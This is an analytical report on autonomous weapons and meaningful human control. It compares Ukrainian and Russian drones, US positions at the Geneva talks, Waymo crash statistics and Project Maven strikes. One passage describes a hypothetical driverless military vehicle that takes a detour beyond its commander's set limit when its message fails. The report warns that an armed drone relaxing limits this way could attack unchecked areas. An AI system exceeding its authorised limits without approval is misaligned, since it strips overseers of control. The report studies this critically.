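In the usual Ukrainian system, the pilot chooses the target and the drone only finishes the attack. CSIS found that people made the engagement decisions and could override the autonomous functions. Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. The ICRC's proposed treaty would still permit most of these drones because a person has picked the target. The jamming argument conflicts with the proposed treaty only when the link fails before anyone has picked a target, and some drones have reportedly chosen their own targets.

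Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told *New Scientist* about an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier. Ukrainian forces programmed ten quadcopters before launch and sent them towards Russian positions with no video or control link. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said of such a drone. Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

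On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (LB.ua, 2026), an interview with an executive of The Fourth Law, reports that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had chosen its own target. Investigators found an Nvidia computer module and unencrypted object-recognition software, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026). *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

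The attack shows that the technology that defeats jamming can also kill people whom nobody chose as targets. It doesn't prove that autonomy made the result worse, because a Russian pilot could have hit the same petrol station on purpose.

### What hit rates leave out

A hit rate measures how often a drone reaches its target, not how often the target was lawful or how many civilians were nearby. If a pilot mistakes a farmer's truck for a military one, terminal guidance makes the farmer more likely to die.

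Even the hits may be inexact. CSIS notes that precision is not very high, and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a particular point of the target. That may be enough to disable a vehicle on an empty road, but it is more worrying on a street where people may be nearby.

A strike in Iran shows that accuracy helps little when the choice of target is wrong. On the first day of the US-Iran war in 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them children under 12. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite analysis by Amnesty International showing that the building once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. The school was walled off from the compound sometime between 2013 and 2016. If the planners relied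 on old information about the compound, a more accurate missile would just have been more likely to hit the school.

Ukraine also wants autonomy to protect its own soldiers. CSIS describes taking them out of direct combat as the military's central objective, because Russia has far more people to draw on. Protecting soldiers does reduce harm, but it is different from sparing civilians, and hit rates are better evidence of the first than of the second.

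### Why existing law might be enough

The United States has argued for years that the Geneva talks should consider the benefits of autonomy as well as its dangers. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the talks, makes the point that taking these opportunities can be as important as minimising the risks. The United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) lists five ways in which the technology could reduce risks to civilians:

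- munitions that destroy or disable themselves
- better awareness of civilians and civilian objects on the battlefield
- better estimates of what an attack will do
- automatic identification, tracking, selection and engagement of targets, for greater speed and accuracy
- less need to fire immediately in self-defence

Only the fourth item on the list requires a machine to select and engage targets. The ICRC itself wants weapons that disable themselves when nobody can supervise them, and software can warn a commander about civilians while leaving the decision to a person. Most of the list therefore supports using more technology but does not show that requiring human control would do harm.

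The US working paper *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) calls the law of war "a robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. The principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply whether a soldier or a computer fires the weapon. On this view, governments should ask whether people can use a particular weapon lawfully in a particular attack, and they don't need a separate rule about how much a machine does.

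A separate rule for autonomous weapons could forbid the less harmful weapon. Suppose an enemy radar stands near some houses, and jamming prevents a pilot from guiding a drone to it. The commander can shell the area or send an autonomous drone that recognises the radar and carries a small warhead. If the drone is more precise, the duty to take precautions favours it. The ICRC's proposal would forbid the drone, because it would allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. That excludes the places where extra precision could save the most civilians.

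This is a serious problem for a strict rule. The ICRC supports the rule because nobody can be sure what the drone will meet after launch, so the commander may be wrong to think it is more precise. The commander may also have other choices, such as a fibre-optic drone or waiting. Whether the rule would reduce or increase deaths depends on how often the autonomous weapon is the best one available, and on how honestly commanders would judge that without the rule.

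The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) identifies the key issue as whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. It calls for practical steps to reduce unintended attacks and for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that also appears in the US directive on autonomous weapons. A commander could meet this standard by choosing the weapon, the area and the type of target, without approving each strike.

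### The comparison with driverless cars

People who favour faster approval of driverless cars make a similar argument. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, and automated cars would kill 80 on the same journeys. If a regulator waits, out of caution, for cars that would kill only ten, 20 more people die for each year of delay.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, made this comparison at the Geneva talks. In its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), CNAS argued that a ban based on current technology makes little sense because the technology may improve. The sensors and software that help a car avoid pedestrians might one day help a weapon avoid civilians. CNAS still agreed that the talks should focus on the role of people.

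The argument works only if the machine is safer, which is much easier to check for cars than for weapons. Researchers can compare robotaxi crash records with those of human drivers. Armies rarely publish comparable figures on civilians killed per strike, and often don't have them. An enemy also uses camouflage and decoys to fool a weapon, and may change them once the weapon can recognise the old ones, whereas other drivers don't usually try to fool a car. A government could accept the argument for cars and still reject it for weapons until similar evidence exists.

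### Unproven abilities and extra strikes

Arkin compares real soldiers with robots that engineers have not yet built, and he acknowledges this. His list of "daunting problems" includes putting the laws of war into a form a machine can use and distinguishing combatants from civilians better than people can. He also thought it was too early to know whether the project would succeed.

The ethical governor depends on solving the second of these problems. It can block an attack on a civilian only if the robot has already classified the person as a civilian. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes this objection and notes that telling civilians from fighters is extremely hard even for people when the fighters don't wear uniforms. The paper still allows that robots might one day be statistically better soldiers. Image recognition has improved greatly since Arkin wrote,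 but recognising a tank is much easier than telling whether a man with a shovel is digging a trench or a grave.

The robot in this comparison also has better equipment than the soldier. If wall-penetrating radar helps a machine find civilians, an army could give the same information to a person. A fair test would compare an autonomous weapon with a trained operator who has the same sensors and is just as far from danger.

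Not all crimes in war come from fear or anger. Arkin's own list of reasons people kill civilians includes ethnic cleansing, collective punishment and profit. Leaders who want those things could write them into a robot's orders, and the robot would carry them out. Some soldiers refuse such orders or fail to shoot. Arkin cites an American study of the Second World War in which only 15% of the men interviewed had fired at enemy positions. Historians have questioned that figure, but human reluctance to kill presumably saves some lives, and autonomous weapons would lack it.

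Even if each strike became safer, armies might carry out more of them, and total civilian harm could rise. CSIS reports that one or two guided drones can often do what used to take eight or nine. An army could save the spare drones, or it could use them to attack several times as many targets.

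## The case for control through design and command rather than final approval

A third group agrees that people must control autonomous systems but doesn't think a person has to approve each action. It includes philosophers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands and some engineers and military researchers. They argue that final approval isn't enough for control, because the person giving it may have too little time, information or skill. They also think it isn't necessary, because people can control a system by how they build and test it and by the limits they set before switching it on.

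### Approval without control

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires. The car's software then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

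*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a robotaxi that was responding correctly to a school bus until a person told it otherwise. It then passed the bus while students were boarding. There was no crash, and the report does not yet give a cause. People driving five other vehicles also passed the bus.

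Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, gives a deadlier example in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In April 1994, American F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on an American radar plane had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but another controller on the same plane, who was talking to the F-15s, didn't know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. The pilots had full control of their missiles, but this didn't prevent the deaths because they had misidentified the helicopters.

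### Tracking and tracing

If a person's final approval doesn't guarantee control, something else must. The best-known answer, in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose agoraphobia stops them from going outside to help a stranger fails the first condition, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both conditions to it.

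Their first condition is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. We test this by asking what the system would do if the facts or the reasons were different. They give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but only by tracking the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A system can therefore get good results without tracking what its users care about.

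The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justly blame them for those effects. This person doesn't have to be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to judge properly when the crash happens, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

The Harpy, which dives on radars whose signals match a stored type, shows how the two conditions apply to a weapon. Suppose a commander wants to destroy air-defence radars but would not attack one beside a hospital. If the enemy moves a radar next to a hospital, the Harpy dives anyway, so it fails to track the commander's reason for sparing that radar. The commander could avoid this by using the Harpy only where there are no hospitals, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that people can improve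 tracking by controlling the surroundings as well as the machine.

Tracing can fail even if everyone is competent and well-meaning. The Harpy's engineers might know that it can't recognise hospitals but assume that the army is responsible for deciding where to use it. The commander might accept full responsibility but believe that the weapon can recognise hospitals. No one then has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

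An automated car has to track the traffic rules and some of road users' unwritten conventions, but not one driver's personal idea of them. If it can't deal safely with cyclists, a city could give it a separate lane. If the car needs a supervising driver, tracing requires designers to find out whether real drivers are able and motivated to do what the manual requires. Drivers might need extra training or a new kind of licence.

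These tests also explain what went wrong in Austin. The system includes the people who operate it, so the car and the remote worker together had to track the stop arms. They failed to respond to the arms, and this counts as a failure of the system even though the mistake was human.

A person can be in control of a weapon and still act wrongly. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may pass both tests, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander understands the consequences. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. Their account therefore adds to humanitarian law and could not replace it. They also judged that a robot built with 2018 technology would not be under meaningful human control if it started attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment, but they left open that future weapons could be.

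### Four properties for engineers

An engineer cannot build "tracking" directly, so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) derives four more practical properties from the two conditions. One of its examples is a car that can complete a whole trip by itself, but whose driver must watch the road and take over when an alarm sounds.

- **A moral operating domain.** Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which a car can drive itself. Designers should also specify where and how it ought to drive, taking account of things like safety, travel time and independence for older people, and should build it to stay within those bounds.
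- **Compatible representations.** The driver and the software need compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities. It is dangerous if the driver thinks the car is in charge while the software treats the driver as in charge.
- **Ability and authority that match responsibility.** People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. A driver may be allowed to take the wheel at any time, but this means little if the alarm comes at the last second.
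- **Links between the system's actions and human decisions.** People who make morally important decisions about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for what follows. Investigators should later be able to find the decisions behind any outcome, which requires records of choices about design, use and policy.

The third property is probably the most useful, because it identifies approvers who have authority but no real control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who signs off on hiring software's recommendations without assessing the candidates. The first property is the hardest to achieve. The researchers admit that its moral boundaries will stay blurred, because people disagree about values and most values can't be quantified. People must therefore be able to decide when to depart from the boundaries, or not to use the system at all.

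### Control over the life cycle

Military lawyers have reached a similar view by looking at who makes decisions about a weapon and when. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides these decisions among designers, commanders and operators.

Designers choose the training data, the type of software and what the operator sees on the screen. Unrepresentative data can make a weapon repeatedly misidentify targets, so these choices are partly legal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Just Security calls for involving lawyers from the start, because otherwise programmers end up making legal decisions alone.

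Commanders decide whether to use the weapon. They can limit where and when it operates and which kinds of military target it can attack, and they can write rules of engagement, which are orders about when troops may use force. They also have to train the unit, test the weapon in the field, and get another legal review if someone changes it substantially.

Operators guide the weapon, watch it and stop it if something goes wrong. According to Just Security, they may have the least control of the three groups, although public debate usually treats them as the main safeguard. They get tired and overloaded, the weapon may act faster than they can, and a badly designed screen may hide how uncertain the weapon's software is.

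Treaty supporters want many of the same limits as this group, but differ mainly in wanting a treaty to impose them. Article 36 also wants a new human judgement for each attack.

Some people on the other side think existing military procedures are enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an argument by Mark Roorda that NATO's targeting procedures can keep an autonomous weapon under control even if nobody takes part in the final stage of the attack. They agree that control doesn't require someone to be close to the action, but doubt that commanders can do what the procedures ask of them. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would need to consider before using such a weapon. The list includes:

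- its accuracy and explosive power compared with human-operated weapons, and whether civilians may be nearby
- whether it can comply with the law in that particular place
- whether the mission needs closer supervision than usual
- whether staff could switch it off immediately
- whether the enemy could hack it
- how well trained its operators are

A general may be under orders to assess all of these and still not be able to.

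Software agents raise the same problem in offices. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the head of a research group whose software agent handles dozens of emails and meeting requests an hour. Approving every reply would remove most of the agent's benefit. Reviewing overall patterns later would be too coarse to protect, for example, the confidentiality of unpublished work.

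One proposal is for the user to write down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back, all before the agent starts. The user might let the agent decline routine meetings but require it to ask before sending unpublished results to anyone. Afterwards the user inspects the records, including the agent's reasons for its choices, and revises the instructions. A human secretary would pick up many of these rules from colleagues and conversation, but the user of an agent has to state them explicitly.

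This approach also helps with a weakness in simple tests of tracking. A car might brake correctly for every pedestrian and still ignore its passenger's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Baum and colleagues call such plans and values "distal" reasons, and call reasons such as the need to brake now "proximal". Someone who approves single actions mostly sees the proximal reasons, so instructions written in advance may handle the distal ones better.

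### From control to command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want military planners to drop the term "meaningful human control" and aim for "meaningful human command". They build on mission command, which many Western armies use with human subordinates. The commander explains the mission's purpose, the desired result and the limits, together called the "commander's intent", and subordinates decide how to carry out the mission. Hepworth and colleagues would give machines the same freedom within limits that people have tested and certified beforehand.

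They illustrate this with a fictional battle. Enemy air defences prevent helicopters from reaching a badly wounded soldier, so the commander sends the soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle. Its software proposes three routes. The commander picks a partly hidden one, gives concealment priority over speed, and asks to be told about any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey time.

The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3% and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without approval. The commander approves the detour when the message arrives, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

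The soldier might have died if the vehicle had waited for an answer, but the vehicle exceeded its limit just when the commander couldn't stop it. That is acceptable for a slightly longer drive. If an armed drone treated the edge of its search area the same way, however, it could attack people in a place the commander had never checked, and an enemy could cause this by jamming the link. Commanders would need to decide which limits a machine may relax and which it must never cross.

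The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, and then object that this wastes the speed of autonomous systems and fails when communications are lost. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never required such an operator, so much of what Hepworth and colleagues call command would count as control for them. Kate Devitt's earlier version of "meaningful human command", from 2023, was closer to a set of standing instructions, modelled on the advance care directives in which patients say what treatment they want in case they later can't decide.

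The choice of words may still matter for diplomacy. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) attributes much of the lack of progress in the UN talks to states insisting on "meaningful human control" as the test that separates acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. A new phrase might not help much, since governments that disagree about control could disagree about command too.

Mission command also depends on mutual trust, which a machine can't provide. Hepworth and colleagues accept this and ask only that the commander have justified confidence in the machine. They also note that researchers measure shared understanding only on the human side, usually with questionnaires. A commander may therefore have no reliable way to check whether a machine has interpreted their intent correctly.

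### Proof before use

Certification is one way to justify that confidence. Cummings argues for "meaningful human certification" at two levels instead of meaningful human control. Senior people would first certify that a target is legitimate and specify under what conditions. The manufacturer and the armed forces would then have to prove that the weapon can identify and attack such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. They would also have to show that it responds properly to unexpected events and is well protected against hacking. Cummings thinks armies would be obliged to use a weapon that passed.

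This would put the burden of proof on those who make and buy the weapons. Cummings also wants the United States to stop indemnifying manufacturers against battlefield accidents.

Cummings thought in 2019 that the Tomahawk cruise missile already met the standard when used against fixed, well-mapped targets. The most serious mistakes with such weapons happen earlier, when people choose the target. In May 1999 an American GPS-guided bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates and the review process missed the error. A Tomahawk hit the school in Minab in 2026. Testing the weapons more thoroughly would not have prevented either strike, so the first level of certification matters at least as much as the second.

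Moving targets make the second level much harder. Cummings wrote that engineers could not predict when image-recognition software would misidentify something. The software has improved since then, but enemy disguises and the lack of published data on human mistakes still make it hard to prove that a weapon does better than people.

Ben Green (2021) makes a related argument about the algorithms that governments use to help decide matters such as bail and welfare. Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on human oversight and concluded that officials often can't do the oversight expected of them. Green argues that these policies can make things worse, because a flawed algorithm looks acceptable when a person supposedly has the final say. If the algorithm causes harm, the agency that uses it and the company that sold it can blame that person.

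Green would require a two-stage process before an agency uses an algorithm. First, the agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide empirical evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval.

A similar rule for robotaxis would have required Waymo to show how often remote workers answer questions about school buses correctly. Such a rule would be harder to apply to weapons, because governments withhold test results from the public to keep them from enemies. A parliamentary committee or independent inspectors could see the evidence in private, although this would be weaker than what Green proposes.

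Green warns that an agency may trust a human reviewer too much, and a commander may trust a certified weapon too much in the same way. A certificate is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and it stops being good evidence when the software or the enemy's tactics change.

### Whether control at a distance is still control

Nobody has a good way to measure tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people must decide how reliably a system should respond, and to whose reasons. A robotaxi's passenger may be in a hurry while a cyclist wants more room and the city wants less traffic, so two people watching the same car could disagree about whether it tracks the right reasons. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, found an ambiguity in the account, and Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe meaningful human control as more a philosophy of control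 than a theory people can act on.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines data on how people interact with partly automated cars and questionnaires about their experience of control. This is useful, but drivers can feel in control of a car that ignores something important. It may be better to test the car's response to one reason at a time. Engineers can measure whether it stops for a school bus in rain, in low sun, or when a lorry hides one of the stop arms. Someone still has to decide which reasons the car should respond to.

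Spreading control among many people may also leave nobody in control. Designers can assume that commanders will catch a problem that commanders assume designers have fixed. The Black Hawk accident happened even though many people in the organisation had the job of preventing it. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a weapon. This is true, but tracing also requires one person who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it. The records that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want would help investigators find out who decided what, but legal blame is a separate matter and comes too late to prevent the harm. A better safeguard would be to name one person who must understand the whole system and can forbid its use.

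Finally, commanders cannot foresee everything. Just Security concedes that no testing can predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts. Reviewing the records and improving the instructions, as Baum and colleagues suggest, helps the next time but does not help the people harmed by the first mistake. That may be acceptable when an office agent wrongly declines a meeting, but it is much less acceptable for a weapon, which strengthens the case for tight limits and for keeping someone who can still stop the weapon.

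## Do autonomous systems make fewer harmful errors than people?

Arkin expects robots to break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, and Cummings wants manufacturers to prove that a weapon identifies targets better than people before an army uses it. Both ideas depend on comparing how often machines and people make harmful mistakes. Driving has the best data for this, and no comparable data exist for weapons. American companies must report their driverless cars' crashes to the government, and one of them, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars drive.

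### Waymo's crash record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo did the research itself, but the government publishes the crash reports and Waymo releases the mileage, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

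The study sorts crashes into 11 types, such as collisions at intersections and collisions with pedestrians, and compares Waymo's rate per million miles with the rate for people driving in the same areas. The human figures come from police crash records and state traffic estimates. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. The study gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figures to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police.

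The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) looked at the mix of crash types for every company that files reports, and its results are consistent with this.

Waymo has since applied the same methods to the 271.3 million driverless miles its cars had covered by June 2026. The cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over that distance. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. They had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. The reduction was smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 instead of 169.

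Waymo vehicles had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 expected. Because that percentage is based on so few crashes, the true reduction is uncertain, and a standard calculation for small counts gives a range of about 85% to 99%.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made an independent comparison, *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Their main difficulty was that companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people often don't report real crashes. So they read the written account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. About 22% of the 736 incidents from all companies passed this test, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars, which covered about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

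The table gives Waymo's crash rate divided by the human rate, so 0.32 means 68% fewer crashes per mile. If the 95% interval includes 1, the data cannot rule out that Waymo did no better than people.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Hit the car in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
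| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The overall result is strong. The poor figure for cyclists is based on only three crashes, too few to support a conclusion, and Waymo's own figure for cyclists, from more than five times as many miles, is much better.

### What the figures compare

The size of Waymo's safety advantage depends on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo estimates that people have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive and adds an estimate for unreported crashes, while Teoh and colleagues count police reports from the whole urban area. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than people by Waymo's method and 76% fewer by the other. When Teoh and colleagues counted crashes of every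 severity, the advantage in San Francisco shrank to 35%.

Empty cars also affect the injury figures. Nearly half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt, however well the cars drove. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not a seat is occupied, and that crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% less frequent.

The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for predicting what happens if robotaxis replace ordinary drivers, but a car can beat it without driving as well as a careful person. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make a car "safe".

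Another objection is that Waymo's cars are newer than most and have better safety features. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles allowed for this by comparing Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. According to Waymo, its cars still had 90% fewer injury claims.

The figures also compare a human driver with software and its remote support staff together, not with software alone.

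Waymo's crash record is little guide to the safety of other companies' cars. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that nobody can calculate crash rates for companies that don't publish their mileage. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, a free system also meant to work without a driver, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system had only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about three times every 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate.

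### Faults that every car shares

A self-driving car can have a low crash rate and still make errors that few human drivers would make. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. A human driver would probably have got out to look, but the robotaxi tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

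Cruise ended its driverless operations that month, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxis in 2024. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate whether Cruise's cars crashed more or less often than human drivers, because Cruise had not released enough mileage data.

Waymo's trouble with school buses is less unusual, since people pass stopped school buses too. But thousands of Waymo cars run the same software, so they all share any flaw in it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into the problem in October 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes drove on before the bus had turned off its red lights or pulled in its stop arm.

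Shared software should also make faults easier to fix. Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025. It said it had finished updating them by 17 November, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. But on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the update, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026).

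At least one of the later incidents was partly due to human error. In Austin in January 2026, the car stopped correctly, but a remote worker gave it the wrong answer. Better software for recognising buses may not prevent that kind of mistake.

Austin's schools have recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's have reported six. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no ticket involving a school bus since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a ticket. NHTSA is now examining what caused the incidents and whether the fix was adequate.

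The recall filing mentioned no collisions, so these violations do not appear in Waymo's crash rates. Those rates do not distinguish between a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone and one that waits.

Flooding led to another recall in 2026. NHTSA found that Waymo's software might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. By 20 April, Waymo had updated the maps in every affected car and tightened its limits on driving in bad weather while it worked on a permanent fix. A human driver can make the same mistake, but a software flaw can lead many cars in a city to make it in the same storm.

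### Why rare harms take so long to measure

Deaths matter most, but they are the hardest harm to measure because they are rare even with human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at around 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. Even a company whose cars haven't killed anyone would need to record a very large number of miles to show that their rate is below 1.09.

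If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles is *e* to the power of −*rn*, provided deaths occur independently and the rate stays the same. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *r*, the company needs enough miles to bring this chance down to 5%:

- *e*^(−*rn*) = 0.05
- *rn* = 3.0
- *n* = 3.0 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

In other words, the cars must drive far enough that people would on average have caused three deaths over the same distance. With fewer miles, a clean record could easily be luck. The human drivers in the IIHS study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, people driving Waymo's 50 million miles would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with about a one-in-three chance of none. Waymo's record of no fatal crashes over those miles is therefore weak evidence.

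The mileage the company needs rises with each death, to about 435 million miles after one and about 578 million after two. The requirement therefore depends on which deaths count. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a passenger in one of the others. Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, described it as the first fatal US collision involving a car with no one in the driver's seat. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

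It is fair to count the San Francisco crash, although nobody blamed the Waymo car, because the human benchmarks also include drivers who did nothing wrong. Leaving out only Waymo's blameless crashes would make its cars look safer than they are. Waymo accepts that it does not have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately, and combines them with serious-injury crashes.

Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. If driverless cars were 20% safer than people, they would cause about 43 deaths over 5 billion miles, compared with about 54 for human drivers. It takes about that many miles for the difference to exceed what chance would usually produce. Waymo's cars drove about 170 million miles in the year to June 2026, and at that pace 5 billion would take nearly 30 years. The fleet is growing, so it should take less time than that.

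By then the cars will be running different software. Waymo combines the miles from all software versions because splitting them up would leave too few for reliable comparisons. This is reasonable if each version is at least as safe as the last, but a rare and deadly fault introduced by an update could go unnoticed for a long time among hundreds of millions of safe miles.

Simulation is a faster way to compare automated and human drivers. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software would prevent many of the deaths human drivers now cause. The method cannot reveal new kinds of accident, such as a car pulling over with someone underneath it, because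 it only reconstructs crashes that human drivers have had.

### Project Maven and civilian deaths

To compare weapons in the same way, researchers would need to know how many strikes an army carried out, how many civilians each one harmed, and whether software helped choose the target. They would also need the same data on similar strikes in which people chose the target without the software. Armed forces may not know all this, because a crew that fires a missile from far away may never learn who was in the building.

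The closest thing to such a comparison concerns Project Maven, the US military's image-recognition programme. Shabibi (2026) wrote *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* for The Intercept with Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. The article's central finding is that civilian deaths rose when the military introduced the system. Shabibi found no evidence for supporters' claim that the system reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

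The article describes a 2019 strike in Barisha, a Syrian village. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most of their surveillance was trained on it. About 300 metres away, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press. Maven detected their vehicle, which the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two of the men, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

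The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review it opened after an NPR investigation. This is one reason reliable error rates are so hard to get, since a strike counts as a success if the army's own records list the dead as fighters.

Maven, used here as a decision-support system, correctly identified a vehicle. The mistake was treating the vehicle as a threat. The case therefore doesn't show that an autonomous weapon would have made the same mistake, or that the commander would have made a better decision with more time.

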